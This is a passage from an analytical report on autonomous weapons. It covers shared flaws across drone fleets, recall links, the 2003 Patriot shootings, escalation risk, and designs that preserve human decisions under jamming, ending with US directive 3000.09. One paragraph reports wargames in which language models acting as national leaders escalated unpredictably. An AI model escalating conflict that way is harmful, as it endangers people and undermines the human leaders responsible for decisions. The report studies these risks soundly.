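A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it may have broken the law and owe compensation for the attack on the bus even if no court can convict anyone who took part. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) treats this responsibility separately from that of individuals for war crimes.

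## Accidents and escalation when no one can recall the weapon

Courts and compensation deal with a mistaken attack after it has happened, but someone who can stop a faulty weapon may prevent many more. This gives armed forces a practical reason to keep people in control, whether or not a human decision to kill has any special moral worth.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sets law and ethics aside and assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions. He argues that complex software will still fail sometimes, so armies should ask how much harm a weapon can do after it starts to fail and before someone corrects it. He calls this the weapon's damage potential. It depends on the warhead, the number of shots on board, how fast the weapon attacks, how far it can roam, and how long people take to notice the fault and act.

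Scharre compares several radar-hunting weapons that could share a seeker, and therefore a fault. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has picked. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, so it has far more chances to mistake something else for an enemy radar. Each can hit only one wrong target, but a drone carrying several missiles could repeat the error until it had fired them all, unless it needed a person's approval before each shot.

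Most of the weapons discussed so far, like the Harpy, are single-use. One faulty loitering munition can make only one mistaken attack, perhaps on a family's car, and a recall link could at best prevent that attack. The damage could be much greater if an army launches hundreds of weapons with the same software.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Suppose an army launches 1,000 one-way drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing, independently of the others. The army should expect about 10 errors, and the number will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time.

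Now suppose the errors come from a single flaw shared by all 1,000 drones, with a 1% chance of being triggered in any launch. The average is still 10 errors per launch, but 99 launches in 100 produce none and the other produces 1,000. If the army makes 50 such launches with the same risk each time, the chance of at least one mass failure is about 40%.

Real fleets fall between these extremes, since low sun or an unfamiliar paint scheme may affect only the drones in one sector. But shared flaws do occur. Scharre recounts how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though the date line's location was well known.

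People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way. This is true of people who judge separately, but less so of operators with the same training who see suggestions from the same software, so adding a person to each attack does not make the errors fully independent.

The ability to recall drones matters most when they all share a flaw. Suppose the flaw is triggered and the 1,000 drones attack at a steady rate over two hours. Headquarters notices after 12 minutes, when 100 have attacked. If a recall order reaches every remaining drone, no more attack. If jamming lets only 60% of them receive the order, 460 attack in total, and if the drones have no receiver, all 1,000 do. This assumes that headquarters finds out. Without video from the drones, the first report may come from the people under attack. An army without a recall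 link could limit the damage by launching 100 drones at a time and waiting for results, but it would give up the advantage of attacking all at once.

An enemy who broke into the link might also take over the whole fleet. Scharre calls cutting the link for this reason "a strange choice", because malware can still get in during maintenance and the army loses its means of regaining control. In the example, a recall order that reaches 60% of the drones lowers the average from 10 errors per launch to 4.6. Cutting the link would reduce errors only if keeping it gave an enemy more than about a 0.5% chance per launch of turning all 1,000 drones on the wrong targets. Nobody has published figures for the risk of errors or of a takeover in a fielded weapon.

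### A weapon the Pentagon declined to field

The US military has already rejected one weapon over this kind of risk. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes LOCAAS, a small munition that American engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 110 km, search roughly 160 square kilometres and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link could have solved the problem, Work writes, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities, so the weapon never entered service.

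Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, does not conclude that people must always be able to intervene. His counterexample is the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition finds its own vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and Work warns that requiring this could drive commanders back to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. He is right about the CBU-105, because a recall order would arrive too late to help, but his argument applies much less to a drone that searches for two hours.

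Work also points out that people often misidentify targets, and he cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted. Human operators made most of those errors. If human-approved drones made independent errors 2% of the time, they would make about 20 errors in every launch of 1,000. That is twice the average for the drones with the shared flaw, so the flawed drones would do less harm over many launches. But an army can usually absorb 20 errors a day, and it may not be able to absorb 1,000 in two hours, particularly if the drones are attacking its own troops.

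### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Both batteries had crews who could have stopped the system from firing.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the report of the British inquiry, describes the first shooting in detail. On the night of March 22, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on its screen as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The software had misidentified the aircraft because of its flight path and its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

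The inquiry found a long chain of causes:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and was much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
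- The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought that the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting meant risking their lives on a guess that the system was wrong. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

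The crew also had nobody to ask directly, because the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. It thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had had a better picture of the surrounding airspace. They had complete control over their missiles, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the software.

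The official record of the second shooting is less detailed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its Patriot investigation and kept the full report classified. The summary attributes the incident to the aircraft being misidentified as a ballistic missile, but warns that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Scharre, who relies partly on correspondence with an Army researcher, gives a fuller account. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. On April 2 a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" in preparation, but it was in an automatic mode, so the change allowed it to fire. The missile it fired hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. It remains unclear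 why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

If Scharre's account is right, the first crew approved an attack based on a wrong label and the second allowed one without realising it, so they had control in different senses. A recall link might not have saved either aircraft, because neither crew had recognised its mistake at the time of firing.

The Defense Science Board also criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions over Iraq. The system engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 1,000, it would have raised about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. A crew trained to trust every alarm would have been badly prepared for so many false ones.

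The board recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already advised crews to operate the Patriot manually. But the board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable. Manual operation might have spared the F/A-18, but in a heavier attack it might also have let a missile through.

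Scharre accepts that people failed to prevent the shootings but argues that they stopped more from following. He suggests that a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is plausible for the Tornado, because other aircraft could have descended towards a battery with faulty identification equipment. He thinks the cause of the F/A-18 loss was too rare to have recurred. Nobody has estimated how many aircraft the crews saved by putting their systems on standby, and that precaution did not save the F/A-18. The two cases are good evidence that people in control can still make fatal mistakes, but weaker evidence that people prevented many more aircraft from being shot down.

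### How an accident could escalate

The Patriot shootings did not cause a political crisis because the victims were allies. British and American investigators shared information openly, and the British inquiry had access to American witnesses. Two hostile governments would be unlikely to do this, and an accident between them might lead to a wider conflict:

1. A weapon attacks something its users did not intend, such as a patrol boat during a standoff.
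2. The other side cannot tell whether the attack was an accident.
3. More weapons are already in flight, and nobody can halt them.
4. The other side retaliates, and the first side responds.

This sequence is most dangerous in a crisis before a war, during a ceasefire, or when a weapon strays into a third country. In the middle of a war like the one in Ukraine, one more mistaken strike usually changes little.

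The type of weapon affects how likely it is to start a war by accident. Scharre observes that nobody can send a Harpy on patrol, because it does not come back, so launching one is already a decision to use force. An autonomous drone that can return might patrol during a crisis and could start the fighting if it attacked by itself. An army that launches one-way weapons only after hostilities begin therefore avoids one route to accidental war, although the weapons may still hit a neutral country's ship.

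After an accident, the government responsible would deny that it had meant to attack, but the denial would prove little because a government that had meant to attack would say the same. Scharre makes this point about the false Soviet missile warning of 1983, which an officer declined to report as an attack. Moscow could have called Washington on the hotline, but would have expected a denial whether or not the United States had launched missiles. Advance notice might at least help friendly governments. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory.

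A recall order can support a side's denial that it attacked deliberately. If the remaining weapons turn back within minutes, the other side sees its opponent give up an attack, which a deliberate attacker would have little reason to do. Without a link, a side might apologize after twenty minutes while the last Harpy still has more than two hours of fuel, and each further strike makes the apology look false. Threats meant to stop the attack don't work either, because the side that launched the weapons can't call them off. It could tell its opponent where the weapons are searching so that the opponent can shoot them down, but that takes a lot of trust in a crisis.

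People normally decide whether to retaliate, and they can choose to wait. Some analysts worry that autonomous weapons on both sides will react to each other before any person can react, in what CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but Scharre points out that a war has no referee to halt it. The comparison fits ships' guns and missile defences that react in seconds better than it fits small drones, which may take a quarter of an hour to arrive and so give leaders some time to think between waves.

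There seems to be no publicly known case of an autonomous weapon setting off a war or a major escalation by mistake. Few such weapons have operated near a tense border in peacetime, so the absence of cases is only mildly reassuring.

### What wargames add

Because there is so little history to study, researchers have turned to wargames. In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, people played out a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces and used those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

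RAND describes the study as exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. A single game can reveal a path to escalation that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how often real governments would take that path, or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships and aircraft. The finding is also about speed, and a recall link doesn't help much if events move faster than the person using it can react. To isolate the effect of recall, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with different players and let only half of them recall weapons.

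More recent games mostly test a different use of AI, in which language models take the place of political or military leaders. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises an early experiment in which five off-the-shelf models, since replaced by newer ones, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. These games are relevant to whether governments should let AI advise them in a crisis, but they provide almost no evidence about a drone that has lost its link, since such a drone does not decide whether its country goes to war.

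### Could independence make a crisis safer?

Losing an unmanned aircraft may provoke a government less than losing a crew, which is one reason for optimism about escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the 150 deaths he had been told to expect would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This supports the argument, though no one can know from this case what he would have done if a pilot had died.

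The argument covers only what happens to the drone. If an unmanned weapon kills twelve sailors by mistake, their government is unlikely to care that nobody was aboard the weapon. Governments may also take more risks with aircraft that carry no crew. If incidents became three times as common and each was half as likely to escalate, the overall risk of escalation would rise by 50%, though nobody has good estimates of either number.

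Another argument is that independence strengthens deterrence. An enemy who expects to stop an attack by jamming may be tempted to start a war, and weapons that work without a link remove that temptation. They could also make a threat more believable, because a government that cannot recall its weapons cannot back down after launching them. RAND's players seem to have reasoned similarly when they used autonomy settings to show resolve. However, RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones, though an ally or enemy may not see replacing crewed systems as a weaker commitment.

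Resistance to jamming probably helps deterrence, but an army can get much of that resistance from weapons that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. The argument that giving up recall helps deterrence is weaker. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it will be safe as long as it holds back, and a weapon that attacks by mistake and cannot be stopped harms an enemy that has held back. There is no public record of governments backing down because they knew that nobody could recall the other side's weapons, which is the evidence the argument would need.

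Dependence on a link can also push commanders to strike early. In the earlier hit-rate example, remotely controlled drones lost more than two thirds of their hits under heavy jamming, drones with onboard guidance as backup lost about a quarter, and drones without a link lost none. A commander who has only remotely controlled drones and expects heavy jamming to begin tomorrow therefore has a strong reason to attack today.

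This seems the most persuasive of the three arguments, because it follows from how the weapons work and does not require guesses about an enemy's psychology. It favours the backup design nearly as much as full independence. But it is untested, since commanders rarely publish why they attacked when they did, and no known case shows one striking early for fear of losing the link to unmanned weapons. Mission plans from Ukraine might eventually show whether units launch sooner when they expect jamming, though deciding to launch a few drones an hour early is very different from deciding to start a war.

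## Ways to keep human decisions when the link is weak or lost

Several designs fall between a drone that a pilot steers by radio for the whole flight and one that nobody can reach after launch. Some make the link harder to break or work with one that carries much less data. With others, the army accepts that the link will fail and decides beforehand what the weapon may do without it. The choice depends on which decision the army wants to leave to a human: steering the weapon, approving each target, calling off an attack, or only setting the limits of a launch.

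### Harder links

The surest protection against radio jamming is to control the drone without radio. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds as it flies. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, who can still turn the drone away at the last second as long as the fibre holds.

Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in the Kursk region who depended on a single supply road, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine has since approved more than 80 models of its own, and one unit flies a drone with a range of about 40 km. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. In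 November, Russia stepped up its use of a cable-controlled version of its Molniya drone, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

These figures count against Michael Carey's claim, written for the Lieber Institute in August 2026, that the requirement for a human to approve every attack is "effectively dead". He accepts that nobody can jam a fibre-optic link but treats it as an exception, while for the National Guard it has become the usual arrangement. His complaint that operators lack time and attention still stands, because a fibre-optic drone needs a pilot for the whole flight.

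Fibre can also improve the pilot's judgment. *Fiber Optic Drones*, a US Army guide (Braszko, 2025), lists clear video as a help in recognising inflatable decoys. Pilots can land the drone beside a road, stop the motors and watch until a vehicle appears, which gives them longer to look at the surroundings. Calibre Defence's *The view from a fibre optic FPV* points out that crews can fly these drones while their own side jams everything in the area, because the drones use no radio frequencies.

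The main drawback of fibre-optic control is the weight of the spool. Calibre Defence reported in December 2024 that one company's spools weighed 800 g for 3 km of fibre and 1.25 kg for 5 km, or about 225 g for each extra kilometre. At that rate a 30 km spool would weigh nearly 7 kg, but a typical FPV drone can lift only a few kilograms, including its warhead. Today's long-range models must therefore have lighter spools, bigger airframes or both. A Chinese company now offers 100 km reels in Russia for about $4,515 each, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). A reel that long may make a drone slower and less agile and leave less room for explosives. The offer is also not evidence that anyone has flown a drone 100 km on one.

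Fibre has also become expensive. Its price rose from about $4 per kilometre in the spring of 2026 to nearly $30 in November, partly because data centres need it too, according to UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material*, which relays a Financial Times report. Fibre for a 30 km drone can now cost nearly $1,000, about twice what Jajcay's team spent on a whole sortie. Some Ukrainian manufacturers are switching to Starlink, according to Report's *FT* (2026). A Starlink satellite terminal costs about $300, according to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times.: Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*. Drones that use Starlink depend on radio again, although satellite links are harder to jam from the ground.

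A drone's fibre-optic line can break. Braszko warns that the drone's own propeller can hit the line, that circling a tree or building can snap it, and that a long line makes the drone harder to control, though he says snagging has been rarer than expected, even in forests. Calibre Defence is more cautious and thinks pilots must limit their manoeuvres to protect the cable. Neither source gives a failure rate. Several lines leading back to one spot can also reveal the crew's position, since the fibre glints in sunlight.

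Relaying messages through other aircraft in short hops can also make radio links harder to jam. The jammer in the earlier example, which drowned out an operator 10 km away, would only match the signal from a relay that was as close to the drone as the jammer was. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) reports a Kyiv research centre's finding that Russia has extended drone control to 175 km with mesh networks.

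A relayed link lets people make the same decisions as an ordinary one, with some delay. It also needs more aircraft, each of which the enemy can jam, locate or shoot down. If a chain has nine relays and each works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only 63% of the time. With a spare at every position, this rises to about 98%, unless the same jammer knocks out both a relay and its spare. Directional antennas would help further, and a large relay aircraft can carry a better one than a small attack drone.

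### Thinner links

An operator who only has to approve targets can manage without live video. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, based its CODE programme on this idea. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes the aim as software that works with limited bandwidth, so that unmanned aircraft no longer need continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator.

CODE's developers were to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, as Paul Scharre told Atherton, a defence journalist. That is about the speed of a 1990s modem. A 25-kilobyte still image contains 200 kilobits, so it takes four seconds to send. (Scharre thought a low-resolution snapshot might get through every other second, which implies images of half that size.)

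A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 111 metres in four seconds, so nobody could steer it by these pictures. But a four-second delay is short enough for a person to examine a parked missile launcher and approve an attack. An approval or recall order of 200 bits takes only four thousandths of a second to send. A person using a low-bandwidth link can therefore still approve an attack or recall the drone, but cannot steer it.

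A link that sends still pictures also resists jamming better than a video link. On the 2-megahertz spread-spectrum link described earlier, live video gained nothing against a jammer, but sending pictures at 50 kilobits per second gains a factor of about 40. Slowing the link to 5 kilobits per second raises the gain to 400, but each picture then takes 40 seconds to send.

Still pictures lose most of the movement. One picture of the six soldiers beside the truck might not show whether they were surrendering. Three pictures would show more, but they take twelve seconds to send. If six aircraft share a link of 50 kilobits per second, each can send a picture only every 24 seconds. If software chooses which pictures to send, the operator won't see anything the software fails to flag.

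An approval can go out of date as well. If the picture takes four seconds to reach the operator, who then thinks for ten, a lorry at 60 km/h has moved 233 metres by the time the operator answers. The drone has to track the lorry in the meantime, and the approval should lapse if the drone loses track of it.

DARPA (2018) described three weeks of CODE tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they worked together while communications and GPS were unavailable for long periods. According to DARPA (2019), one operator could command several aircraft, whereas existing procedures needed at least one operator per aircraft. These are the agency's accounts of its own programme. They cover whether the aircraft could keep operating, and provide no evidence on how well people judge targets from pictures that arrive slowly.

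They also leave open what the aircraft may attack when the link is down. Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, teams of aircraft can "adapt and respond to different targets or threats as they pop up". If that includes attacking a new target before anyone has seen it, no person has decided whether to attack that target, despite the thin link. The software needs a separate rule to hold fire until a person approves the attack.

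### What the weapon does when contact fails

Even a cable can snap, so designers have to choose what a weapon does when it loses contact. It can return, wait, disarm itself, or continue against a target that a person has already approved.

Flying home after losing the link saves the weapon and lets people decide again later, but it takes fuel or battery power. A typical FPV drone has a battery life of about seven minutes, according to Calibre Defence, so one that loses contact after four minutes cannot get back. A drone that does return may bring a live warhead to its own crew. An enemy can also exploit a predictable flight home. Iran says it captured an RQ-170 drone this way, but its account is unproven.

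A weapon that loses its link can wait for a human decision for as long as it can stay in the air. Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a more useful version of waiting, in which drones keep searching but do not attack. When jamming cuts the link, they search areas loaded before launch, in order. If the recognition software finds something on the target list, the drone calculates the target's coordinates and flies back towards where it lost contact. Once it reconnects, it reports the target, and people decide whether to fire at it. Corbett thinks the necessary technologies exist, but no single military drone yet combines them.

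If the drone has to fly 10 km to reconnect, it needs six minutes at 100 km/h, and by then a lorry travelling at 60 km/h could be 6 km away. Corbett's method therefore suits depots and dug-in guns but works badly against moving vehicles, for which the military case for independent search is strongest.

Disarming the weapon when the link is lost gives the best assurance that it will not attack out of contact, but it also lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a short burst of jamming. A designer can allow for brief interruptions, for example by disarming only after 20 seconds without a signal, but the drone covers more than half a kilometre in that time, still armed. If the disarming mechanism fails, a live warhead may be left in a field.

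Terminal guidance lets a weapon continue its attack on an approved target after the link is lost, which is close to what American policy requires of a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact. The weapon still attacks the target the pilot chose, but the pilot can no longer call it off. The software needs to abandon the attack if it loses its lock on the target or if the pilot's approval passes a set expiry time.

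A drone can combine these behaviours, for example by continuing if someone approved the target within the past minute and otherwise turning back. In the earlier example of 100 flights under heavy jamming, requiring a person to choose every target would reduce hits by about a fifth, from 57.5 to 45. Some of the drones that turned back could fly again.

### Limits loaded before launch

If a military lets a weapon search out of contact, people can still decide what it may attack, where and for how long. Work describes such limits in American weapons since the Cold War. CAPTOR, a naval mine fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and detected submarines by sound. It did not attack surface ships, and released a torpedo only when it detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The people who laid the mine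 therefore knew almost everything that mattered about its future targets.

On land, the same limits leave more to chance because a short flight may cross very different places. Carey's proposal for the Lieber Institute tries to address this by dividing the battlefield into map cells. A commander gives each cell a risk class, a limit on how much the weapon may do by itself, and a time window. Each weapon also has a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out a given task. The weapon stores the map before launch and changes its own permissions when it crosses a cell boundary or a time window closes, without needing a message from an operator.

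Suppose a drone with a modest rating takes off at 10:00 to hunt tanks, and jamming cuts its link within a minute. Its route crosses an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position at the front, and an empty stretch of enemy ground.

| Map cell | Risk class | What the drone may do out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Village | High, because of civilians | Fly over, but attack nothing |
| Friendly platoon | High, because of its own side's troops | Fly over, but attack nothing |
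| Empty enemy ground, 10:05 to 10:25 | Low | Search for tanks and attack them |

With one setting for the whole flight, the commander would have to choose between a drone that could not attack over the empty ground and one that could attack in the village. (Carey would let a weapon with a high enough rating choose targets even in a high-risk cell, so the map does not guarantee human approval near civilians.)

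Navigation drift shrinks the usable part of the empty cell, because the drone has to stay at least as far from the cell's edges as its possible position error. Carey would not certify a weapon for a cell if that error could exceed the cell's limit, and the software should also check the error in flight.

Civilians who move are harder to protect. Suppose villagers flee at 10:10 along a track into the empty cell. Headquarters may see them from another aircraft and reclassify the cell, but it cannot send the new map to the drone. The villagers' only protection is that the drone may attack nothing but tanks and must stop at 10:25. These limits may not save them if they pass close to a tank or the software mistakes their tractor for one.

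A commander can plan for some of this movement. If reconnaissance last checked the area at 09:50, the information will be 35 minutes old when the window closes. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 2.9 km in that time, so the cell should count as empty only if nobody was within 2.9 km of it at 09:50. A car at 60 km/h covers 35 km, and applying that distance would rule out nearly every cell near a road. Time limits are therefore much better at guarding against people walking into the cell than against people driving into it.

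When the window closes, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. Loading one requires a link, so a one-way drone that has lost its link cannot resume its search.

Carey argues that commanders can make these decisions carefully and at human speed. That depends on the size of the cells. The dangerous belt in Ukraine is roughly 50 km deep, counting both sides of the front, so a 40 km stretch contains 2,000 cells of one square kilometre. If 20 officers divided the cells among them and reviewed each one every half hour, they would have 18 seconds per cell. Many cells would not change between reviews, and larger cells would reduce the work, but a larger cell is more likely to contain both a village and a tank. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI as long as people make the final designation, but those people could approve cells as automatically as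 an overworked operator approves targets.

He accepts that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". The method leaves better evidence than an unrecorded launch because it records who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expires. But if Sari is right that the duty to verify a target applies to the object the weapon selects, classifying the object's surroundings cannot fully meet that duty.

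### Directives and rules for commanders

A map needs people who understand the weapon and have the authority to send it. Two proposals concentrate on them.

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes advance control directives, written instructions modelled on patients' care directives, in which commanders decide beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do when events are too fast, too slow or too numerous for anyone to follow. Commanders prepare by working with the system in training and simulation. Engineers can slow down a simulated missile defence so that people can examine each decision, or speed up a simulated weeks-long undersea patrol so that they don't lose concentration.

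The directive preserves a decision that a human made deliberately and without time pressure, and investigators can examine it afterwards. Preparing one takes a lot of expert time, and Devitt leaves the legal requirements and operational limits for others to write. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while the people near an autonomous weapon have not agreed to any risk. Doctors can interpret a patient's directive or ask the family when a case arises that the patient did not foresee, but a drone out of contact can only apply what its designers gave it.

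Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, proposes employment principles under four headings:

- **Certification:** the people who plan for and operate the weapons need specific training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** policy should state which commanders may launch which weapons. Deveraux would leave the most controversial ones, which operate deep in enemy territory, to division or task-force level, and let brigades or even battalions launch others.
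- **Restrictions:** staff should complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look civilian.
- **Accountability:** units should report and investigate mistaken attacks, perhaps through a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

The limit on time without contact is especially useful here because it makes a commander plan for a lost link before launch. The principles require training and staff time, and they do not let anyone correct a weapon in flight. In one of Deveraux's hypothetical missions, weapons identify command posts by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions, which a field hospital may also have. Trained staff might spot this problem while planning, but their training will not help if the hospital arrives after launch.

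Deveraux also argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. The same is true of landmines, so the argument is too broad. A definition that counts every weapon as under human control cannot be used to tell a careful launch from a careless one, and his checklist is far better for that purpose.

### Why permission should return slowly

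In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli explains why it is dangerous for a weapon that has lost its permission to attack in flight to regain it as soon as the signal returns. His rule for the weapon's permissions is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." An enemy who controls the jamming also controls when it stops. By pausing it for a few seconds, or supplying a plausible false position, the enemy could reactivate the weapon above a decoy or beside a neutral convoy.

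The software's two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity, because the army may miss a chance to attack if permission is withdrawn unnecessarily, but someone may die if it is restored wrongly.

Suppose the software checks its navigation once a second, and under jamming each check has a 10% chance of passing when it should fail. If one pass restores permission, the weapon has a 99.8% chance of wrongly regaining it within a minute. Requiring five passes in a row cuts that chance to about 0.05%. This rule also delays permission by at least five seconds after a real recovery, during which a drone at 100 km/h flies 139 metres. These probabilities assume that the errors are independent. An enemy who can hold a false signal steady for five seconds defeats the rule, so the software should also require something harder to fake, such as a match with the camera's view or a new, authenticated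 message from the operator.

Oktenli sets out a procedure for designers to adapt to each weapon:

1. List what has to be true for each action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking.
2. Withdraw permission at once when a required condition fails, and restore it only after good evidence has lasted for some time.
3. Tie the restored permission to that evidence, so that it lapses if the target track, position or software version changes.
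4. Have testers attack the recovery process, for example with pulses of interference.

The waiting time should differ between weapons. A ship's gun facing a mass of missiles cannot wait as long as a loitering munition near a town. A person who approved an attack on a lorry before the link failed should have to approve it again if the drone has since lost track of the lorry.

Under this rule, an enemy could protect everything in the area by jamming continuously. Oktenli answers that a weapon that loses permission to attack can still navigate, track targets, relay messages or return. It might also keep permission to attack targets that several of its sensors can confirm independently. These options reduce the benefit of jamming, but an army that adopts the rule still accepts that jamming will sometimes protect a real target, since a drone that only watches a missile launcher does not stop it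 from firing.

Nobody appears to have tested all these designs against each other, so the ratings below are estimates based on how each one works.

| Design | Resistance to jamming | Recall | Fresh human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | High, until the fibre breaks | Yes, almost until impact | High, with clear live video |
| Relayed or directional radio | Medium | Yes, while the link holds | High, with some delay |
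| Thin link with still pictures | Medium to high | Yes, with very little data | Medium, from pictures seconds old |
| Return or wait | Medium, since jamming delays the attack | Only after contact returns | Medium, once contact returns |
| Disarm | Low, since jamming ends the mission | Automatic when contact fails | None, but no attack follows |
| Continue against an approved target | High after lock-on | None after contact fails | Low, since the approval can go out of date |
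| Fixed limits on targets, area and time | High, if navigation works | None, though the search expires | None after launch |
| Carey's map | High, if navigation works | None, though permissions expire | None after launch, but more detailed before it |
| Advance directives and Deveraux's principles | Depends on the weapon | Adds none | None after launch, but better prepared before it |
| Slow return of permission | Lower, since some attacks are lost | Adds none | Medium, if an operator has to approve again |

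## National rules and the treaty talks

The United States has the most detailed public rules on what a weapon may do when it loses contact with its operator. In 2012 it became the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, directive 3000.09, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the defence secretary can replace it without asking Congress. It does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

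### The American rule for lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a drone that attacks only targets its pilot has chosen. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department kept the rule in 2017, when it made only administrative changes to the directive, but left it out of the 2023 version.

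The omission changes less than it seems to, because the 2023 text has almost the same effect as the 2012 rule. Under the 2012 directive, a drone that met the rule could go through ordinary procurement; otherwise it needed approval from three senior officials. The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior approval only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to act as an autonomous weapon. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that any weapon with an autonomous mode therefore needs a review. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jamming cuts the link would need senior approval under either text.

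The 2023 text dropped a requirement about how a weapon behaves when it loses its link. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, the link fails, and the software mistakenly switches to a different truck nearby. The 2012 text specifically required designers to prevent this. Under the 2023 text, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to choose a new target, and the switch is one of many failures that designers must reduce to "acceptable levels". The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure but sets no separate standard for them.

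Neither version of the Pentagon's directive has a specific rule for an autonomous weapon whose supervisor loses contact with it. Only the general rule applies, which requires a weapon to stop or get more input from an operator if it can't finish within its commander's limits. Those limits covered only time until 2023, when the Pentagon added area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The directive doesn't specify how tight the limits must be, and a commander could intend a search of ten minutes or ten hours.

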